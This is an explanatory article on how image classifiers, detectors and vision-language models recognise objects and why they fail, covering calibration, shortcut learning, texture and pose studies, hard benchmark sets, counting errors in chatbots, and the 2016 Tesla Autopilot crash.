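# Object-recognition failures in machine learning and how they can be exploited

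## How does a machine recognise an object?

Object recognition is the part of computer vision that names the things in a picture. Phones use it to sort photographs, hospitals to flag suspicious scans, and cars to find pedestrians, signs and other vehicles. Nearly all current systems are neural networks, which process an image through many steps of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, are learned from example images rather than set by a programmer. This approach took over after 2012, when *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* described a network, now known as AlexNet, that had 60 million weights and sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. Its roughly 1.3 million training images came from ImageNet, a labelled collection that researchers still use to compare systems. AlexNet's top answer was wrong on 39.7% of test images, which was much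 better than any earlier system. Accuracy has risen a long way since, but these systems still make mistakes that no person would make, and some people deliberately try to cause them. Recognition failures can have serious consequences, as in 2016, when a Tesla running on Autopilot did not brake for a truck crossing its path and the driver died.

### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a photograph of a truck on a road as a grid of pixels, each one three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255. A small picture, 224 pixels on each side, has 150,528 numbers. No single number shows that the object is a truck, and most of them change if the truck moves a metre or a cloud passes over, so comparing the picture with stored pictures number by number does not work.

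A network computes features, measurable patterns in the image that help to choose a label. In a convolutional network, the design AlexNet made standard, the first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Suppose one filter is a row of three weights, −1, 0 and 1. Over neighbouring pixels with values 50, 50 and 200, it gives −50 + 0 + 200 = 150. Over a plain patch of 200, 200 and 200, it gives 0. This filter responds to edges where dark turns to light. The next layer applies its own filters to the outputs of the first and can respond to corners or stripes, and deeper layers combine those into patterns that may correspond to wheels or windscreens. Many newer networks, called vision transformers, cut the picture into patches and repeatedly update the numbers for each patch using the numbers for all the others. Both designs end with a list of several hundred or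 a few thousand feature values.

The last step turns the features into one score per label. For each label the network holds a weight for every feature; it multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are only three labels, and the scores (logits, in the technical literature) come to 2.0 for truck, 1.0 for bus and 0.1 for sign. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total:

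probability of a label = *e*^(its score) ÷ sum of *e*^(score) over all labels

| Label | Score | *e*^score | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck | 2.0 | 7.39 | 66% |
| Bus | 1.0 | 2.72 | 24% |
| Sign | 0.1 | 1.11 | 10% |

The output is "truck", at 66%. Softmax calculates this percentage only from the differences between the scores, so it doesn't guarantee a 66% chance that the answer is right. Scores of −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9 would produce the same percentages, even if all three were so low because the picture matched none of the labels. For a photograph of a giraffe, the percentages for truck, bus and sign would still add up to 100%. The scale of the scores also matters. Doubling all three keeps their order the same but raises truck from 66% to 86%.

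Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that would score highly, using either simulated evolution or the network's own gradients (explained below). They found pictures that leading networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence but that people could not recognise as anything. Some resembled television static.

### Training, and what a test score covers

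Before training, the weights and the answers are random. Training requires labelled images and a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. For classification, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the example photograph is labelled "truck", the loss is −ln 0.66, or about 0.42. If the correct label were "sign", the same output would have a loss of 2.32.

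The training program then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The calculation starts at the scores, where the gradient for each label is its probability, minus one if the label is correct. Here that gives −0.34 for truck, +0.24 for bus and +0.10 for sign, so a small step against the gradient raises the truck score and lowers the other two. The program carries the calculation back through the layers to every weight, adjusts all the weights slightly, and goes on to the next batch of images. The procedure includes no description of a truck, so the model can learn to use any feature that lowers the loss on the training images.

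The same training procedure helps to explain why the probabilities can mislead. The loss is never quite zero, so even when a network labels nearly every training image correctly, training can still lower the loss by scaling up the network's scores. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave this explanation in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* for the overconfidence they found in the networks of the day. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made at 0.8 are right. They grouped predictions by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, the average gap was 16.5 percentage points for a 110-layer network, compared with under 5 for a five-layer network of a much older design. Dividing all the scores by one constant,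 chosen using images kept out of training, cut the 110-layer network's gap to 1.3 points without changing any of its predicted labels.

Not all later models are overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the newest designs of that time, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that several more recent networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 9.4 percentage points. Rescaling its confidence reduced the gap to 1.6 points.

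These figures, like most accuracy figures, are for familiar kinds of image. Developers measure accuracy on a test set, which consists of labelled images that they kept out of training. The test images usually come from the same source as the training images, and the score predicts performance in use only if the images in use resemble them. Researchers call a difference between the training images and those in use a distribution shift.

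Even a slight shift in the data can lower a model's accuracy considerably. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They used the same photo-sharing site, a similar range of upload dates, the same kind of paid labellers and the same instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models, with the best model dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%.

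The ranking of models hardly changed on the new pictures, and later models improved on earlier ones by slightly more than they had on the old pictures. This counts against the suspicion that a decade of tuning had fitted the models to the old test pictures, because the later models had been tuned the most and should then have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. A test score therefore seems to be good evidence about which of two models is better, but much weaker evidence about how often either will be wrong on other pictures, even ordinary photographs.

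Rescaling probabilities also works poorly when the images differ from those used to fit the correction. When Hekler and colleagues applied the correction to a network called EVA and tested it on badly degraded images, the calibration error was higher than with no correction. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, a correction fitted on clear pictures barely changed the error on cloudy ones, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, several of them medical. Models adapted from large general-purpose networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and averaging several models also helped. But measures that improved calibration on images unlike the training data often worsened it on familiar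 ones. Even perfect calibration is an average over many images, so it offers no protection on a picture that someone has picked or built because the model gets it wrong.

### Classifiers, detectors and models that use text

Everything so far describes a classifier, which assigns a whole image one label from a fixed list. That works for a picture of one object, but a street scene contains many, and a self-driving car must also locate them.

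A detector finds objects and marks each one with a rectangle, called a bounding box, that has a label and a score. Older detectors first proposed regions that might contain something and then classified each region. YOLO, a widely used family, predicts boxes and labels together in a single pass, which made it fast enough for live video. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a newer design that uses a transformer to produce a fixed number of candidate boxes, each with a label, a centre and a size. During training, an algorithm pairs the candidates with the real objects to get the best overall match.

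The standard test for detectors is COCO, which *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) describes as 328,000 images with 80 categories of object and an average of 7.7 objects per image. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough, and the final score, average precision, is averaged over looser and stricter overlap thresholds. The largest model in *GTR* (2026) scored 59.4 out of 100, the highest in that paper's comparison of detectors fast enough for real-time use. Slightly misplaced boxes also lower the score, so 59.4 does not mean that the model misses four objects in ten. Unlike a classifier, a detector can return no box for an object, which leaves the software that uses its output with nothing to react to.

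A vision-language model learns from images and text together. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced the best-known early example, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Training used 32,768 pairs at a time and adjusted the weights to make each image's list similar to its own text's list and dissimilar to the lists for the other 32,767 texts. To label the truck photograph, a user writes candidate descriptions, such as "a truck" or "a bus". CLIP computes a similarity score for each, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities as before. The user can change the candidate labels by typing new ones, without retraining CLIP.

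Training on such a broad collection made CLIP more robust to distribution shift. On seven collections of images that differ from ImageNet's in natural ways, such as sketches and video frames, the standard classifier ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet. CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted images by up to 75%. When Radford and colleagues then fitted CLIP's features to ImageNet's training pictures, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy on the shifted collections fell slightly. They had no confident explanation, but one possibility is that much of the gain came from patterns specific to ImageNet. CLIP also did poorly on some kinds of image. It identified only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, worse than a very simple model working on raw pixels, and a search of its training data found almost no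 similar images.

Chatbots that accept images write their answers freely, so an answer may not be on any list of classes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared the main types of model on 31,250 ImageNet pictures that they had relabelled by hand. The classifier EVA-02 scored 90.0%, SigLIP 2, which matches images to text much as CLIP does, scored 87.1%, and GPT-4o, a chatbot model from 2024, scored 82.4%. On ImageNet's original labels GPT-4o scored only 76.4%, so nearly half of its apparent deficit against EVA-02 came from human labelling errors that were counted as the model's mistakes. About 38% of the pictures showed objects from more than one class, and about 4% showed none of the 1,000 classes.

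### Accident, altered input and poisoned data

If one of these systems labels a truck "bus", the output alone does not show why. The mistake may be an accident, perhaps because the truck is on its side or covered in snow and the training set had few such pictures. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, classes this problem, called distribution shift, as an unintentional failure. It puts ordinary tilt, zoom and noise in the same category, along with testing in unrealistic conditions.

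Someone may instead have altered the input at the time of use, by changing the pixel values in a file or the object in front of the camera, and left the model as its developers built it. If a person would still see a truck, the altered image is an adversarial example, and security researchers call the attack evasion.

The remaining possibility is data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data. The fault is then in the model's weights, so the model can misclassify a photograph that nobody has altered. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction between attacks during training and attacks on a finished model, and excludes accidental flaws. A backdoor attack involves both stages, because the attacker plants the backdoor by corrupting the training data and later triggers it with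 an input containing a chosen pattern.

Attackers can carry out either kind of tampering without breaking into a system, so passwords and access controls do little to stop them. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that an attacker with an altered picture submits it just as any other user would, and a poisoner can contribute data to a system that accepts contributions.

How much an attacker can achieve depends on what they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its weights, and can compute gradients as the developers did. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send in images and read the outputs, which may be full probabilities or just the top label. Vassilev and colleagues describe a range of grey-box cases in between, such as knowing a network's design but not its weights. They consider black-box attacks the most practical, and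 value white-box tests mainly for showing how a system holds up against the strongest possible attacker. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of research on poisoning, describes two ways a black-box attacker can make up for the missing knowledge. The attacker can send many queries and refine the attack from the answers, or train a substitute model, attack that, and rely on the attack also working on the real target.

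Attackers also differ in whether they want any error or a specific one, which is usually harder to cause. In the worked example, bus scores 1.0 below truck and sign scores 1.9 below it. An attacker who wants any label other than truck only has to close the smaller gap, while one who wants "sign" has to close the larger gap and keep bus below sign. An attacker who poisons the training data can also choose whether to cause errors in general or only on a few particular images. General damage lowers test accuracy, but a model that fails only on one particular truck can still get a normal test score.

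## Why do classifiers confuse things no person would mix up?

Classifiers also make strange mistakes on pictures that nobody has tampered with. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial recognition service three photographs of cows. For cows in an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a score of 0.99. For cows by the sea, "cow" was not among the top five labels, which in one case were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

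A person recognises a cow by its body, wherever it stands. The service had probably learned from photographs in which cows nearly always stood on grass, so grass had become part of its evidence for "cow". Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the object. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued that reliance on shortcuts underlies many failures of neural networks. They noted related behaviour in animals and students, and suggested that shortcut learning may be common to all learning systems.

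### A cue that is right 95% of the time

A small invented example shows why training rewards shortcuts. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. In 950 of them the animal has its usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. The network can also compute a shape feature, but some animals face away or stand behind fences, so shape points to the right animal in only 800 photographs. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the photographs divide like this:

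| | Shape right | Shape wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background right | 760 | 190 |
| Background wrong | 40 | 10 |

The two features disagree in 230 photographs, and the background is right in 190 of those, or 83%. The model therefore gets the lowest loss by giving the background's answer a probability of 83% whenever they disagree. Given a cow on sand, it will answer "camel" even when the shape feature points to a cow.

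Once the model uses the background, it also gains little by learning more about shape. A model that always assigns each animal a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69. Using shape alone would lower that to 0.50, a drop of 0.19. Using the background alone would lower it to 0.20, and adding shape would then lower it to 0.16, a further drop of only 0.04.

The finished model correctly labels 95% of test photographs from the same source as its training data, but it gets every cow on sand wrong. A perfect shape feature would solve the problem, because the model could then ignore the background and bring its loss close to zero. But most of the loss that remains after the model learns the background comes from just 50 photographs, and a large network can reduce it by memorising them instead. Some shortcuts are also patterns too faint for people to notice, and attackers can exploit them.

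### Animals in unfamiliar places

To measure the effect of background properly, Beery and colleagues used camera traps, fixed cameras that wildlife biologists leave outdoors to take pictures when something warm or moving passes. All the pictures from one camera have nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses the moment or the framing. The collection had 57,868 pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal, such as bobcat and coyote. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures taken on even-numbered days at ten of the places, then tested it on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same ten places and on pictures from nine new places.

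The classifier mislabelled 19% of the pictures from familiar places and 41% of those from new places. The mix of species was similar in both, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. Adding more pictures from the same cameras did little to close it. When the test used only the part of each picture around the animal, training on all the training pictures instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new places from 80.6% to 83.4%. Beery and colleagues estimated that a classifier needed about 10,000 examples of a species to do as well at new places as it did at familiar ones with 500.

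Cropping the pictures in this way removes most of the background. It cut the error to 8% at familiar places and 20% at new ones, so the scenery probably caused many of the mistakes. But some of the improvement may have come from making the animal larger, because the classifier shrinks every picture to 299 pixels across. Even with cropped pictures, the error rate more than doubled at new places. A crop still contains a little background, and the places also differed in lighting, type of camera and viewing angle.

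Detectors did less badly at new places, where their average precision was 71, compared with about 77 at familiar ones. Camera traps take pictures in short bursts, and when the researchers scored only the most confident detection in each burst, the results were about 85 at both. *WildIng* (2026) combines the same pictures with others from the Serengeti to test how well models carry over from one region to another.

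### Surface against outline

A shortcut can also be part of the object itself, such as the pattern of its surface. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape, as people mostly do, or by surface pattern. They used style transfer to repaint one picture with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, labelled that picture "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence.

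The full experiment used 1,280 such pictures, made from 16 kinds of object. People saw each one for 0.3 seconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. They were told there was no right answer, and their instructions didn't mention shape or texture. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 42.9% for AlexNet.

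ImageNet itself seems largely responsible. Geirhos and colleagues repainted its pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that an object's surface no longer helped to predict its label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time. They also tested a network that could use only patches nine pixels wide and ignored how the patches were arranged. The right label was among its top five answers for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 10% of repainted ones. Small surface patterns are therefore enough to identify many ordinary ImageNet pictures, so a network trained on them has less to gain from learning whole shapes.

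The texture explanation became very influential, but Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that the repainting also carried over colours and bits of outline from the second object. It covered the background too, so there was much more evidence for the texture's label than for the shape's. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also argue that a choice between conflicting cues doesn't show how much a model needs either cue in an ordinary picture.

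So they removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a grid of nine squares and shuffled them. Using 36 squares also broke up smaller shapes, such as a wheel or an ear. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that kept the main edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people and 12 models labelled the same pictures, 50 for each of 16 kinds of object. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each one's score on the original pictures.

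| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture reduced | Greyscale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling an image's 36 squares leaves the texture inside each square intact. If the basic ResNet-50 had relied mainly on texture, its accuracy should have held up fairly well, but it fell by almost three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the model relied mostly on local shape, meaning parts and short stretches of contour.

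The columns are hard to compare with each other, however, because the treatments were not equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. That imbalance alone would make shape look more important. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet. Comparing people and models within a column is safer. Under every treatment, the basic ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than people did, and the difference was very large with 36 squares.

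The two experiments contradict each other less than their titles suggest. A network may need local shape to recognise an ordinary cat and still classify a picture as an elephant when elephant skin covers all of it. But the evidence does count against the idea that convolutional networks rely on texture by design. Geirhos and colleagues had already changed ResNet-50's preference by changing its training pictures, and in the newer experiment a modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy it kept when 36 squares were shuffled. The task also matters, since ResNet-50 depended more on colour when Burgert and colleagues trained it on medical images and more on texture when they trained it on satellite images.

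### Objects at odd angles

Photographers usually show an object from the front and the right way up, so training sets contain few school buses lying on their sides. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects found around traffic, such as buses, fire engines and traffic lights, all belonging to ImageNet classes. Graphics software let them turn and move an object without changing its shape, its surface or the plain background.

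The classifier Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83% of the computer-made images that showed objects from ordinary viewpoints, compared with 77% of real ImageNet photographs, so the artificial look of the images was not much of an obstacle. When the researchers chose positions and angles at random, the classifier was right only 3% of the time for the median object. Its wrong answers included 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Turning an object by eight to ten degrees sometimes changed a correct label to a wrong one. The classifier did far better on balls, which look much the same from every side, so the angle seems to have been a main cause of the errors.

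The 3% figure overstates how bad the problem would be in practice. The random positions included objects so far from the camera that they looked tiny, and people would probably struggle with some of those images too. But Alcorn and colleagues also found real photographs of overturned vehicles that the classifier got wrong, and a person could easily recognise the objects in many of the computer-made images it failed on.

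ResNet-50 also misclassified 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, and YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different collection, failed on 75.5% of them. Adding failed poses to the training set did not help much, because the retrained network still did poorly on new objects of the same classes. *Objaverse* (2022) extended the test to a much larger collection of 3D objects, each shown in 12 random orientations. Models often recognised an object in at least one of the 12 images but were right far less often on any single image.

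### Photographs that models get wrong

ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues chose because a model had failed on them (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019). Despite the paper's title, they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The researchers downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes and discarded any that ResNet-50 labelled correctly, or for which it gave the correct label a probability above 15%. From the rest, they chose clear pictures that showed a single class. For dragonflies, the ResNet-50 filter reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925, and a further filter for variety and a check by hand left 80.

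DenseNet-121, a network that was not used to choose the photographs in ImageNet-A, labelled about 2% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% on normal pictures of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%, but that figure is for graduate students who had memorised the class list, so it may not apply to everyone.

The 2% figure measures performance on hand-picked failures, not how often DenseNet-121 fails in general. A photograph chosen to defeat one network nearly always defeated another. Networks with different designs seem to learn many of the same shortcuts from the same training pictures. The researchers looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described some of these shortcuts. Models labelled feeders as hummingbirds, snow as shovels, and leafy branches as capuchin monkeys. They labelled an alligator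 swimming in a river as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the frame.

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues controlled how photographs were taken instead of selecting images that models got wrong. Paid online workers photographed everyday objects, varying the background, rotation and viewpoint. The researchers used the pictures only for testing, so no model could learn the photographers' habits. Models performed 40–45% worse on *ObjectNet* than on other tests.

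Odd angles and backgrounds don't explain all of that drop. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, pointed out that many of the photographs contain several objects, although a classifier gets credit for naming only one. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), showing the models just the object in question improved their performance by 20–30%. A classifier that names the table when the official answer is the teapot on it has made a mistake that a person could make too. TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) reported that people can usually name the objects in these photographs without difficulty but occasionally find one confusing.

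### What broader training changed

By 2021 the best models scored much higher. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 that was equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. CLIP got 77.1% of ImageNet-A right, compared with 2.7% for the ResNet, and 72.3% of ObjectNet, compared with 32.6%. CLIP had trained on about 300 times as many pictures as ImageNet contains, but quantity alone probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since Hendrycks and colleagues had found that ten times as much labelled training data raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by less than ten points. Variety may have mattered more. In a collection drawn from across the internet, more of the cows stand somewhere other than a field, and the text often describes more than one thing in the picture.

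Models have also come to depend less on texture and local shape. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, CLIP resembled people more closely than any of the other 11 models. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) compared weak and strong models on objects at strange angles and also tested the effect of the background. Replacing the background with plain grey lowered the accuracy of most models but raised that of the best. Rotating the background behind an upright object made the weak models somewhat less accurate and did not affect the strong ones.

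Developers still use these tests but have had to adapt them. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which describes a successor to CLIP with the best results of its time on many tests, evaluates the model on all of ObjectNet's classes. Earlier comparisons often used only the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, which favoured models that were good at ImageNet in particular.

The older confusions are most likely to persist in models trained on narrow data. A wildlife classifier trained on pictures from ten cameras, or a medical classifier trained on scans from one hospital, can still learn features of the scenery or the scanner along with the thing it should recognise. In large models trained on much of the internet, the clearest failures now involve familiar things with an unfamiliar detail.

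### Dogs with five legs

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed chatbots pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as dogs with five legs, birds with three, shoes with an extra stripe in the Adidas logo, and chessboards with a piece missing. They asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal had. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly.

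On the altered pictures, the models' average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of all their answers would have been right for the familiar version. The 17% somewhat overstates their performance, because one of the seven tasks used yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, which a model can get half right by guessing. Average accuracy on the other six tasks, which all involved counting, was 11%, and for animal legs it was 2%.

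People can make this mistake too, but mostly when they have to hurry. Vo and colleagues gave the leg-counting task to 78 people and varied how long each picture stayed on the screen. With 0.2 seconds, people counted correctly for about half of the altered animals, and 34% of their answers were the usual number of legs. With two seconds, they were right 94% of the time, so the pictures were clear enough to count from. The researchers tested people only on legs, so there is no human score from this experiment for the other tasks.

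The chatbots' mistakes may arise after the image processing. Vo and colleagues examined a small vision-language model in which one network turns the picture into numbers and a language model uses them to write the answer. A simple classifier working directly on those numbers told four-legged animals from five-legged ones 95% of the time. The complete model was right half the time and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. The number of legs was available to the language model, but it gave the usual answer anyway. The language model in this study was tiny by current standards, so this explanation may not hold for the largest systems.

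It does fit some of the results for larger systems. Writing the name of the subject on the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered average accuracy by 4.5 points. Removing the background more than doubled accuracy, to 38%. The background did not make the legs or stripes harder to see, so its main effect was probably to make the subject more recognisable and the familiar answer more likely. This shortcut is like relying on the grass behind a cow, except that the model recognises the animal correctly and then gets its legs wrong. Among the open models that Vo and colleagues tested, larger versions gave the familiar answer more often than smaller ones.

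GPT-5, released in August 2025, averaged 31% on the altered pictures. It had become good at counting chess pieces (85%) but counted the animals' legs correctly only 5% of the time. Several generations of models have followed, so current ones may do considerably better. Researchers were still testing for the problem in May 2026, when *CounterCount* (*CounterCount*, 2026) examined how prior knowledge affects the way these models count.

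Models from late 2025 were also weak at some basic visual skills. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives results for BabyVision, a set of puzzles such as counting stacked blocks or following a line through a tangle. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%, while people scored close to 100%. On counting blocks, the best model scored 20.5%.

High scores on other picture tests can hide such weaknesses, because a model can sometimes answer without using the picture. In a study covered by The Decoder, Asadi, O'Sullivan, Cao and others gave four leading models the questions from six visual tests without the images. The models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. The wording of a question is often enough to suggest the expected answer, just as grass in the background can suggest a cow.

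Asking a model to look harder does not help much. When Vo and colleagues told the five chatbots to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image, accuracy rose by about two points. Letting OpenAI's o4-mini crop and enlarge the pictures also added about two points, partly because it used those tools on only 30% of the questions. Training a model to locate each thing it counts worked much better. Moondream, a small model with 2 billion weights, marks the position of every leg before giving a total, and it counted the legs correctly on 74% of the altered animals.

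## Did the car in the 2016 Tesla crash mistake a white truck for the sky?

Most of the failures described so far happened in tests, but on 7 May 2016 one happened on a highway near Williston, Florida, where a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a truck that was turning across its path. The car was running on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and its driver, Joshua Brown, died. Investigators found that the car's makers had not designed it to recognise vehicles crossing in front of it, which explains its failure to brake whatever the light. Many people know the crash as one in which the car's camera mistook a white trailer for bright sky. That account goes back to a statement Tesla made about eight weeks after the crash, and investigators never confirmed it.

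### The last two minutes

The fullest account is *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was heading east on a divided highway with a speed limit of 65 mph. Autopilot's cruise control held the speed and kept a distance from any vehicle ahead, while the Autosteer function kept the car in its lane. The truck, pulling a 53-foot refrigerated trailer, came from the opposite direction and turned left towards a side road. The car hit the right side of the trailer and passed underneath, and the impact sheared off the car's roof. The car then travelled about 910 feet in all, going through two wire fences and hitting a utility pole.

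The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, also sent a team to the site and published the findings in *Special Crash Investigations* (2018). The timeline below combines the car's data with estimates based on the two agencies' measurements.

| Time before the collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 6.2 minutes | The driver switches on Autosteer for the last time |
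| 1 minute 51 seconds | The driver raises the cruising speed to 74 mph, his last recorded action |
| 1 minute 35 seconds | The cruise control stops registering any vehicle ahead |
| Up to 10.4 seconds | The two drivers could first have seen each other |
| About 7 seconds | The whole truck is in clear view and probably starts to cross |
| About 5 seconds | The truck comes within the radar's specified range of 525 feet |
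| 2 to 3 seconds | The front of the truck reaches the car's lane |
| 0 | The car hits the trailer at 74 mph |

The figure of 10.4 seconds is the time a car takes to travel 1,132 feet at 74 mph. A low crest in the highway west of the junction limited the view to that distance. NHTSA's investigators returned with a rented car and a rented truck to measure how long an approaching driver could see the entire truck and the junction, and found it was a little over seven seconds. Either would have been enough time for an attentive driver to react.

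The truck blocked the road for much less time than that. If it started from a standstill in the gap between the carriageways, as its driver eventually said, it needed 6.3 to 7.3 seconds to reach the point of collision. The car hit the truck about 45 feet behind the truck's front bumper, and NHTSA estimates that the truck was moving at 15 to 18 mph by then. The front of the truck must therefore have entered the car's lane only two or three seconds earlier. A person watching the road could have seen the truck turning and braked before it reached the lane, but a system that reacts only to objects already in its lane would have had very little time.

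The car may have gone 95 seconds without a vehicle ahead simply because the road was quiet, as the cruise control looked for vehicles travelling in front of the car in the same lane. The failure came in the last few seconds, when the truck arrived and the data didn't change. The car had a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when it detects an imminent collision. Both were on, but neither activated. The NTSB found no sign that the car had detected the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The car's speed stayed within a fifth of a mile per hour for the last ten seconds.

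### What Tesla and its supplier said

Tesla gave its first public explanation on 30 June 2016, in a blog post reproduced in full in CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)*. The post said that neither the driver nor Autopilot noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky". Tesla offered no camera image or other evidence for this, and it could not have known what the driver noticed or whether he was looking at the road.

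Mobileye, the company that made the chip that processed the camera's images, gave a different explanation. Its spokesman, Dan Galves, said that the current generation of automatic emergency braking was designed to avoid rear-end collisions, not to respond to a vehicle crossing from the side. Mobileye expected to add detection of vehicles turning across the car's path in 2018. Tesla replied that it ran its own software on top of Mobileye's system, and that since January 2016 Autopilot had been able to brake for anything that interrupted the ground ahead of the car, if the radar gave a consistent signal. Tesla now blamed the failure to brake on the trailer's high white side together with a radar signal that "would have looked very similar to an overhead sign". Both statements are in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system*.

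A car's radar could plausibly confuse a trailer with an overhead road sign. Radar measures an object's distance by timing the reflection of a radio pulse. The car's radar sat behind the front grille, below the level of the trailer's floor, so part of the beam could pass between the trailer's wheels. A truck crossing at a right angle also has almost no speed towards or away from the car, so the gap closes at the car's own speed, as it does with a bridge or a road sign. Cars must not brake for signs they pass under, so the software has to ignore some strong reflections. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign" for this reason. Ackerman, in *Fatal Tesla Self-Driving Car Crash Reminds Us That Robots Aren't Perfect*, thought that a high trailer standing across the road could easily cause this confusion, but added that outsiders did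 not know the details of how Tesla's radar worked.

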